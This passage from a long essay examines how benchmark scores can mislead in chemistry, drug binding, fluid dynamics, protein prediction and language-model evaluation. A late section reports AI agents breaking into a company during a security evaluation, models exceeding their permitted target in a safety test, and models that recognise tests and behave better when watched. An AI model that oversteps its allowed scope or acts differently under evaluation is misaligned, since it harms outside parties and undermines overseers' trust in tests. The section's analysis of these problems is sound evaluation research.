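Some evidence also supports the opposite strategy, in which laboratories agree on one protocol. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which results varied substantially less between laboratories when they shared a protocol than when each used its own. It also cites an analysis of ecological experiments in which more uniform methods did not consistently help, perhaps because the sites differed too much. Even where a shared protocol makes a result easier to repeat under that protocol, it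 does not show whether the result holds under a different one.

### Failure to repeat and failure to extend

The best-known replication project in psychology repeated 100 published studies. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Some of the effects that failed to replicate may have been chance results that would have disappeared even if the same team had repeated the study the next day. Others may have been real in the original setting but absent or weaker in the new one. A single replication by a different team can't distinguish between these two explanations.

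Several replications of the same study can better distinguish a fluke from an effect that depends on the setting. If ten laboratories each estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1, and the true effect is the same everywhere, their estimates should have a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the effect varies between laboratories as in the worked example, the standard deviation should be about 0.22. A wide spread therefore suggests that the effect depends on the setting. Results clustered tightly around zero suggest that the original finding was a fluke, or that it depended on something that none of the ten laboratories reproduced.

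The insect study, published in 2025, made this kind of comparison. Its laboratories had harmonised their protocols more closely than replications usually do, yet the effect of the treatment differed significantly between laboratories in the experiments on the sawfly *Athalia rosae* and the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Chance alone would rarely produce differences that large, so at least part of the problem in these experiments was that results from one laboratory did not extend to others.

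Repeating an experiment in many laboratories doesn't test whether the result holds for other stimuli if every laboratory uses the same ones. Yarkoni makes this criticism of a large replication of *verbal overshadowing*, in which describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise later. Dozens of researchers around the world took part, and their combined result was precise. He calculates that the result reveals little about verbal overshadowing in general, even on very conservative assumptions about how much the effect varies with other factors.

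## Prediction benchmarks in chemistry, biology and physics

Natural scientists increasingly use benchmarks to choose between prediction methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists examples from meteorology, medicine, neuroscience, materials science and other fields. In these sciences, a theory or a new measurement can often provide a second check on a method that scores well, which is an advantage over image recognition.

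### Density functionals

Chemists calculate the energies of molecules because energy differences determine whether a reaction will proceed. An exact calculation takes far too long for most molecules, since the computing time grows exponentially with the number of electrons. *Density functional theory* (DFT) instead uses the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. In principle, a rule called the *exact functional* gives the exact energy when applied to the exact density. Nobody knows the whole rule, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximate functionals. A program searches for the density that gives the lowest energy under the chosen functional, and reports that energy.

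Developers usually judge a functional by its average energy error on a set of reference molecules. Some derive their functionals mainly from known physical constraints. Others start from a flexible formula and tune about 20 parameters until it gives the right energies and shapes for perhaps a few hundred molecules, according to *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), an article from the institute where some critics of this practice worked.

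In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) tested 128 functionals from several decades on 14 atoms and positive ions with two, four or ten electrons. They compared each electron density, its slope and its curvature with an accurate reference calculation. Densities improved along with the theory until the early 2000s, then got worse, which they blamed on functionals that gave up physical rigour for the flexibility to fit data. The top-ranked functionals all came from theoretical approaches, while the worst were either from before 1985 or purely fitted.

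The sample originally included some negative ions. The physicist John Perdew, who joined the project later, pointed out that they should not be there, because many functionals cannot bind the extra electron. In the negative hydrogen ion, for example, about a third of an electron escapes. Medvedev had noticed the decline before the ions were removed, but the trend became much clearer afterwards.

### How an energy can be right when the density is wrong

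Sim, Song and Burke (2018), in *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*, split the energy error into two parts. Let $E$ be the exact functional and $n$ the exact density, and let $\tilde E$ be an approximate functional and $\tilde n$ the density it produces. Then

$$\tilde E[\tilde n] - E[n] = \underbrace{\big(\tilde E[n] - E[n]\big)}_{\text{functional error}} + \underbrace{\big(\tilde E[\tilde n] - \tilde E[n]\big)}_{\text{density-driven error}}$$

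The second part can't be positive, because $\tilde n$ is the density that makes $\tilde E$ as low as possible, so it can cancel a positive functional error. The table gives some of their results in kilocalories per mole, where chemists usually aim for an error below about 1. The PBE functional was derived without fitting, while MN15 was heavily fitted.

| Atom and functional | Functional error | Density-driven error | Total error |
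|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, PBE | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hydrogen, MN15 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Helium, PBE | 7.5 | −0.7 | 6.8 |
| Helium, MN15 | −7.1 | −3.9 | −11.0 |

MN15 gives a good energy for hydrogen because two fairly large errors cancel. Developers who tune only the total energy cannot distinguish this from a functional that is right for the right reason. But cancellation also makes PBE look more accurate than it is, although nobody tuned PBE to hydrogen's energy, and for helium MN15's two errors add up.

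### Were the test systems a fair sample?

The chemist Kasper Kepp objected in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"* (2017) that the 14 systems have little to do with chemistry. Ten of them are ions with charges from +3 to +8, whose electrons sit extremely close to the nucleus, and such ions do not occur in ordinary reactions. The original comparison also took its energy errors from a different set of systems, mostly molecules. The nine functionals that broke the trend all came from one research group, so he thought it an over-generalisation to say that DFT as a whole had strayed.

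Kepp then calculated energies for most of the same ions. The fitted functional M06-2X, which had ranked very low on densities, gave some of the best energies. PBE0, which had done well on densities, was one of the worst functionals he tried on boron, the case closest to real chemistry. In a follow-up, *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), Kepp swapped the densities of four functionals that had ranked very differently. For the ions, this changed the energies by less than 4 kilojoules per mole (about 1 kilocalorie per mole). Medvedev and his co-authors replied that they had chosen the atoms and ions only to reveal internal problems in the methods.

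Sim and colleagues went further and argued that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure error. An energy is a single number, but a density has a value at every point in space, so its error can be measured in endless ways. As a deliberately silly example, they measured the error in helium only at the six distances from the nucleus where the density from M11, another fitted functional, happens to cross the exact one. M11 then has no error and ranks first. They preferred to measure a density error by its effect on the energy, and by that measure they found no evidence that fitted functionals have worse densities. One of the three, Kieron Burke, helped to create PBE, so he was not defending his own work.

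Their measure makes sense for someone who wants energies, but, as they acknowledge, it can miss a density error that matters for another property. And in some calculations, such as those of reaction barriers and negative ions, density-driven errors are often large enough to affect the energies chemists need.

The most useful reply repeated the test on better-chosen systems. *Electron density errors and density-driven exchange-correlation energy errors* (Mezei, Csonka and Kállay, 2017) added ten small molecules, including water and carbon monoxide, to the original atoms and ions. It also averaged each functional's errors, whereas the original ranking used the largest. When Mezei and colleagues ranked 25 methods by largest error, the positions of seven depended on the curvature of the density in a single ion, Ne⁶⁺. With averages, the fitted functional M06L did clearly better than the simplest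 kind of functional, although the original ranking had put the two about level. Even so, the best functional of each type was derived from theory, and the paper upheld the original study's broad conclusion.

Later work mostly agrees with them about theory-based functionals but gives less reason to distrust fitting. *Accuracy of Charge Densities in Electronic Structure Calculations* (2024) found that most of the more sophisticated functionals gave consistently good densities for a set of small molecules. These included both r2-SCAN, which is built on theoretical constraints, and ωB97X-V, which has fitted parameters. *Information-Theoretic Appraisal of Electron Densities* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about the theory-based functionals SCAN and PBE0 from its own calculations. Fitting to energies can evidently spoil the densities, and probably did in several functionals of the early 2010s,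 but it doesn't always do so.

### A functional with 385,000 parameters

*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network functional from Microsoft Research with 385,217 parameters. Its training set had about 400,000 energy differences, or roughly one per parameter. The older fitted functionals had something like ten molecules per parameter, so by this crude measure Skala should overfit much more.

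Skala seems to avoid this problem. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, its weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best established functional in the comparison. Luise and colleagues checked the density using the *dipole moment*, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. The typical regularised error was 4.4% for Skala and 5.2% for the best rival.

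Skala's training probably helped. In the first and longest stage, Skala was trained to predict accurate energies from fixed densities produced by another functional, so training could not offset errors in the energy by distorting the density. In a short second stage, Skala used its own densities, and the researchers tracked dipole errors as well as energy errors. After about 2,000 steps, both fell together.

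The variety of the data also seems to matter. According to theory, the kinetic part of the correlation energy must be positive. A version trained only on the energies needed to separate molecules into atoms mostly violated this rule, while the version trained on the full dataset satisfied it without having the rule built in.

To make the energy test fair, Luise and colleagues removed from the training data every molecule of more than two atoms that had the same pattern of bonds as a molecule in their two main test sets. They note that several competing functionals, including another well-known neural network, were trained on parts of GMTKN55. The dipole test is slightly less independent, because they monitored the same 151 structures during the second stage. Monitoring gives much weaker feedback than training on the structures, but an outside group's test on other molecules would be more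 convincing.

### Drug binding

A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and drug designers want to predict how tightly a candidate molecule, or *ligand*, will bind. PDBbind is a collection of about 20,000 structures of proteins with ligands attached, along with their measured binding strengths. Developers train models on its "general" and "refined" sets and test them on a smaller "core" set. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured strengths.

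According to *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), most entries in the core set share a protein, a ligand or both with an entry in the training data. The core set may also be easier because its structures are of higher quality and its ligands are smaller on average.

Training and test data can overlap even without exact matches, since two proteins with different sequences can have nearly the same binding site. Graber and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, therefore compared three-dimensional structures. They removed training entries that were too similar to test entries, as well as near-duplicates within the training data, and called the result CleanSplit. When they retrained leading models on it, benchmark scores dropped markedly, so the overlap had raised the published scores considerably. Some of the drop could come from having less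 training data, and retraining the models with the same number of entries removed at random would show how much.

There is no natural line between "similar" and "different", so every clean split depends on a threshold that someone chose. In the second version of *GEMS* (2025), the data record for CleanSplit, a correction to the similarity scores changed which entries belonged to the dataset. The record includes the similarity of every pair of entries, so other researchers can apply a different threshold and see whether their conclusions change.

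Removing the overlap leaves another problem. As *Redefining the task of bioactivity prediction* explains, datasets derived from PDBbind typically contain only one ligand for each protein target. A model can then do well by learning roughly how tightly each protein tends to bind things, without learning what distinguishes a good ligand from a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average binding strength varies between proteins with a standard deviation of 1.6, and that different ligands of the same protein vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that ignores the ligand and always predicts the protein's average has a correlation with the measured values of

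$$\frac{1.6}{\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.2^2}} = 0.8$$

A drug company usually has one protein and thousands of candidate ligands. Despite its respectable-looking score, the model can't help choose among them, because it gives every candidate the same value. This is a setting gap, and a test with many ligands per protein would expose it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that PDBbind also contains several common errors in protein and ligand structures, which may reduce the accuracy of models trained on it. Fixing these errors might raise scores while removing the overlap lowers them, so a change in score is hard to interpret unless researchers make one correction at a time.

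### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

A new method can also look good because it is compared with one that performs poorly. Gundersen and colleagues describe two common ways this happens in machine learning. Researchers may choose a weak *baseline*, the existing method used for comparison, often because they copied the experimental design of an earlier paper that had done so. Or they may tune their own method carefully and leave the baseline at its default settings. In both cases, the claimed improvement is misleading even if the new method's score is accurate.

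The equations of fluid dynamics rarely have an exact solution, so standard programs divide space into a grid and compute the flow of a liquid or gas in small time steps. Many researchers have trained neural networks to compute it faster. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed this work in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared their network with a weak baseline.

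Speedups are easy to exaggerate because a standard program can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. Suppose a network simulates a two-dimensional flow 50 times faster than a standard program on a fine grid, but is only as accurate as that program on a grid four times coarser in each direction. The coarser grid has 4 × 4 = 16 times fewer points and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the standard program would need 64 times less work and would be faster than the network at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim therefore ask researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to use a standard method that is efficient for the type of problem.

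They also found signs that researchers tend not to report failures, which skews the whole literature toward successes. Neural networks may still be useful for fluids, and the 16 papers with adequate baselines may describe real gains, though selective reporting could affect those too.

### Predicting the effects of switching genes on or off

In biology, several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping to predict how changing the activity of one gene affects the activity of thousands of others. A common score is the average distance between the predicted and measured activity.

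Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. None of the models beat the baselines. For experiments that changed two genes at once, one baseline just added the effects of changing each gene alone. If one change raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and the other raises it by 1, this baseline predicts a rise of 3. It cannot predict interactions between genes, which are often what a biologist wants to find.

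The score may be at fault rather than the model. Changing one gene often has little effect on most others. If 100 of 10,000 genes change by 2 units and the rest stay the same, a model that predicts no change has an average error of 100 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.02. A model that finds all 100 changes but is off by 0.05 for every gene has an average error of 0.05, so it looks worse. Losing to a simple baseline on such a score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, but the score also gives no evidence that it has learned something useful.

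Different measures can help. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, combined three in its 2025 contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge: the average error, whether a model had identified the genes that really changed, and whether its prediction resembled the effect of the right experiment more than the effects of others. A model that predicts no change does badly on the last two. However, a team may still raise its combined score by neglecting one measure if it gains more on the other two.

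### Leakage across the sciences

The overlap in PDBbind is an example of *leakage*, in which a model gets information that it would not have in real use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined political science studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared after they corrected the errors.

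Leakage can occur even when no test cases are copied into the training data. Researchers sometimes fill in missing values with averages over the whole dataset before splitting it, so the training data contain information about the test data. This widens the gap between benchmark scores and scores on fresh data, and a properly separate test set exposes it. Such a test set can still miss leakage from an input that is a consequence of the diagnosis. For example, a model that predicts who has high blood pressure might use whether the patient takes blood-pressure tablets as an input. It will do equally well on next year's records from the same clinics, but it will fail on the undiagnosed people it was meant to find.

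It is hard to estimate a rate of leakage from the 294 papers, because the survey includes only papers that somebody had checked, and researchers are more likely to check a result that looks too good. A field with many known cases may just have more careful critics. But the survey does show that leakage occurs in more than one discipline, and not only in language models whose training data contain test questions.

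### CASP and predictions made in advance

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, has tested such predictions since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have determined but not yet published, or are about to determine. Competing teams receive only the sequences and must submit predictions before the structures become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

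A standard score is the *global distance test*,

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within $d$ ångströms of their measured position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If a prediction gets 60% of them within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all within 8, it scores about 84. Because the score gives credit at several distances, one badly misplaced loop does not ruin an otherwise good prediction.

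The timing is the main safeguard, because the answers are not yet public and so cannot be in anyone's training data. Each round also uses new proteins, so a team can't improve its score by repeated submissions as it could on a fixed test set. All teams predict the same targets, so none can pick favourable ones. Teams may submit several predictions for each protein, but they must name their first choice in advance, and assessors can rank them on that one alone. This removes most of the selection effect that helped companies on Chatbot Arena.

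AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, made CASP famous by substantially outperforming all previous methods there, and the result has held up well. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls the first Nobel Prize for research driven by a benchmark. Biologists could soon compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures that had played no part in the contest, which is a stronger check than the CASP score.

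Even when a target's structure is unpublished, the protein may have close relatives among the published structures, much as the PDBbind test entries did. CASP therefore separates targets with a known relative from those without one, so that readers can see how well a method does on the harder cases, which a single average would hide. Other fields could do the same even where they can't get unpublished answers. A common substitute is to test only on data published after a model was trained, but this needs the same separation because laboratories keep studying relatives of the proteins they already know.

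CASP's targets also depend on what laboratories happen to be working on. A round has at most a few hundred targets, often fewer. If scores vary between proteins with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 100 proteins has a standard error of 1.5 points, so small differences between leading teams may be due to chance. Proteins that are hard to study in the laboratory rarely appear, so the size of the setting gap is unknown for the proteins where a prediction would be most valuable. As predictions approach the precision of the experiments, assessors find it harder to tell whether a remaining difference is an error in the prediction or in the measurement.

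The score measures only part of what biologists want to know. Many proteins change shape as they work, but an experiment often captures only one shape. A prediction can match that shape closely and still be wrong about how the protein moves or which drugs it binds. CASP has added categories for protein complexes and for proteins with ligands attached, among others, and a high score in the original category doesn't guarantee a high score in these.

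## Whether a score measures what it is named for

Language-model benchmarks often miss even more of what people want to know than CASP's score does, because names such as "reasoning" and "bias" cover far more than any set of questions can test. *Construct validity* is how well a score measures what it is named for. When construct validity is low, the construct gap $U - Q$ is large.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the question cannot be answered. A model that assumes men are stronger may pick John, but so may a model that simply reasons badly.

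Measuring the wrong thing is a different fault from overfitting. A model that scored 95% on BBQ would probably score about 95% on a thousand new questions of the same kind, so the fresh-data gap would be close to zero. The score could still depend more on careful reading than on freedom from bias, and the new questions would not reveal this because they have the same weakness.

### Whether benchmarks with the same name agree

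Donald Campbell, the psychologist who warned about corrupted indicators, also wrote a 1959 paper with Donald Fiske that proposed a way to check what a test measures. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly even if they use different methods (*convergent validity*). They should also agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*).

Desai and colleagues adapted this idea to language models. They scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They grouped the rest by the ability or property each is said to measure, and compared the model rankings.

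BBQ's accuracy score did badly on this check. Its average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet this score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Gender bias rankings on one benchmark also agreed more closely with its racial bias rankings than with gender bias rankings on another benchmark.

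A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often agreed as well as two reasoning benchmarks did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring method predicted agreement better than sharing a concept did. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade free-form answers mostly formed their own group.

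Two tests can be highly correlated without measuring the same thing. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Stronger language models likewise tend to do better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad either, since a concept such as safety may have several separate parts. The wording of BBQ's questions independently suggests the same problem as the correlations, which strengthens the case against its accuracy score.

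### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how researchers design and justify such benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189. A language model then screened out those that seemed irrelevant, and 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about the ability being measured, the task, the scoring and the claims.

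The reviewers coded 46 papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present evidence that the score measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
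| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

About half of the definitions concerned terms whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". (The paper's text gives 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix imply slightly more than half.) The reviewers judged that about 96% of the papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions. The definitions and tasks therefore seem to be a bigger weakness than exaggerated conclusions.

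Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, including what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the choice of task and metric.

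The second recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds, because about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Suppose a model scores 60% on a reasoning test, but a quarter of its answers are marked wrong because they are in the wrong format. It got 60/75 = 80% of the remaining answers right, which is probably closer to its reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

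They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Despite probable contamination, they consider it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. A score's construct validity therefore depends on what people take it to measure.

The review describes what researchers wrote, so it can't show how many of the 445 benchmarks mislead. A benchmark may measure its construct well even if nobody has defended it in print. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential.

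### From a score to a claim about ability

*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument. If $M$ is the measurement, $A$ a set of assumptions and $I$ the conclusion someone wants to draw, then

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

A researcher has to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it depends on, collect evidence for and against them, and weaken the conclusion where the evidence is poor.

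Their main example is ImageNet, where the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The claim that the 2015 program misclassifies 3.57% of images in general requires three steps:

1. **From the test images to all images of the same kind.** The model must be independent of the test set, and the test images must be a large enough random sample. The set is large enough, but years of reuse have compromised the independence.
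2. **From this kind of image to other collections.** Performance must stay about the same when the images, the classes or the metric change. Error rates do not, although rankings mostly do.
3. **From these collections to image classification as such.** The classes, images and metric must represent the task. But 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and about a fifth of the images could reasonably have more than one label.

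The metric also causes problems in the third step. A program gets five guesses per image and is scored as correct if any of them matches the label. If an image of a dog in a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as wrong, although they describe the image much better.

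The claim about a 3.57% error rate therefore fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the weaker claim that programs which do better on ImageNet tend to be better at classifying images.

Choosing a model by its score also assumes that the metric reflects how serious the model's mistakes are. On WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, the neural network GraphCast beat the leading physical model on several key measures, but it tends to produce blurred forecasts at longer ranges. Blurring can improve a forecast's score. Suppose a storm with winds of 100 km/h is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. A forecast of 50 km/h for both towns describes weather that cannot happen, but its average squared error is only $50^2 = 2{,}500$. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and off by 100 km/h in both towns the other half, so its average squared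 error is higher, at 5,000.

Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds from surveys of their families. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Such outcomes may still be predictable with better data, because the study covered only 4,242 families and missed some relevant facts. For example, one child had better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

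### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one *harness* (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with another.

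The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
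|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the difference between their scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Changing the effort moves the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only about 3. The Standard score therefore seems to depend heavily on how well Astra can reconstruct its understanding of a game from its own notes.

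People can reasonably disagree about whether that skill should count. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and a common harness allows comparisons between companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected to these conditions two months earlier. Under them, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move, and could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that the settings greatly affect scores. A person who forgot all her reasoning after each move would also play badly, even if she was able to learn.

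The 62.7% is therefore better for comparing Astra with a rival under identical conditions, while the 99.9% better indicates how well Astra plays such games with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim otherwise, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where the improvement was 55 points instead of 92.

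### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified, which scores code with automatic tests, contains mainly simple bug fixes from a few well-known projects. The setting gap may therefore be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the construct gap separately by asking people to judge the same fixes.

METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these. To allow for this strictness and inconsistency, METR divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

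After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 points lower than test scores. Without it, the difference was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI fixes as often as they reject good human ones. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the adjusted difference look too large.

METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

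| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by either standard, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Claude models' code. The exact times are unreliable because few tasks in the benchmark are very short or very long, but the table shows that changing what is measured can change the ranking as well as the scores.

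Some rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about conventions, so the tests overstate the models' usefulness less for that person. METR also stresses that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. So the result is not evidence that the models cannot write acceptable code.

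The tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit found. METR's maintainers checked a few fixes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only 1 of 27 bugs. With so few bugs, the true share could be as high as 19%, so this result does not contradict the audit.

### Models that recognise a safety test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. This matters most for safety, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

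OpenAI built a safety test in response to an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

These are rates of behaviour, and how often each model recognised the test is a separate quantity. Let $r$ be the share of tests a model recognises, $p_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and $p_0$ its rate in the rest. The test then measures

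$$t = r\,p_1 + (1-r)\,p_0$$

If a model does not mistake ordinary work for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in real use should be close to $p_0$, the rate in tests it does not recognise. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 20% of the others. It will misbehave in 2% of all tests, about a tenth of its rate in real use.

Finding no misbehaviour can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3%. If it recognised 90 of them as tests, only the other ten show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit for such cases rises to about 26%.

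Recognition alone could explain Astra's improvement only if Astra recognised almost every test. If Astra still had a 48% chance of misbehaving in each test it did not recognise, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in ten such tests would be $0.52^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Near-perfect recognition is possible if all the tests contain the same obvious clue. Recognising a test could also make misbehaviour more likely, since a model might attack targets more readily if it believes they are fake.

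Researchers can remove clues that a model is being tested, or compare runs in which its written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it does not. The comparison misses cases where the model recognises a test but does not write this down. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it may reveal dangerous behaviour only after the model has caused harm.

### How much theory a benchmark needs

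One response to these problems is to develop a theory of the ability before writing any questions. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's account requires that the ability exists and causes the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl define an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to observable tasks, which together form a *nomological network*.

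Freiesleben prefers the network. In a leading theory of human intelligence, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logical puzzles, and it is related to other abilities such as working memory. The network shows that a test made up only of number sequences would leave out much of reasoning. He rejects Borsboom's account for language models because nobody has shown that these models contain anything corresponding to an ability as broad as reasoning. He admits that the relations found in people may not hold for language models, but thinks the human theory is a good starting point because readers will interpret the word "reasoning" in its human sense.

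There is a good case against requiring a full theory before measuring. People built useful thermometers long before physicists could explain temperature, and they improved the instruments and the theory together. A network for language models needs data about which abilities go together, and researchers can get these data only by running imperfect benchmarks. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models.

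A narrow score is often enough when the decision is also narrow. A developer who wants to know whether a change improved a model's arithmetic can use GSM8K without a theory of reasoning, as long as the model still makes enough mistakes on it. Calling the score "accuracy on school arithmetic problems" avoids most of the doubt about whether it measures what it is named for. DARPA's first benchmarks had similarly modest aims. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, researchers have since returned to broad claims about ability, now supported by benchmark scores.

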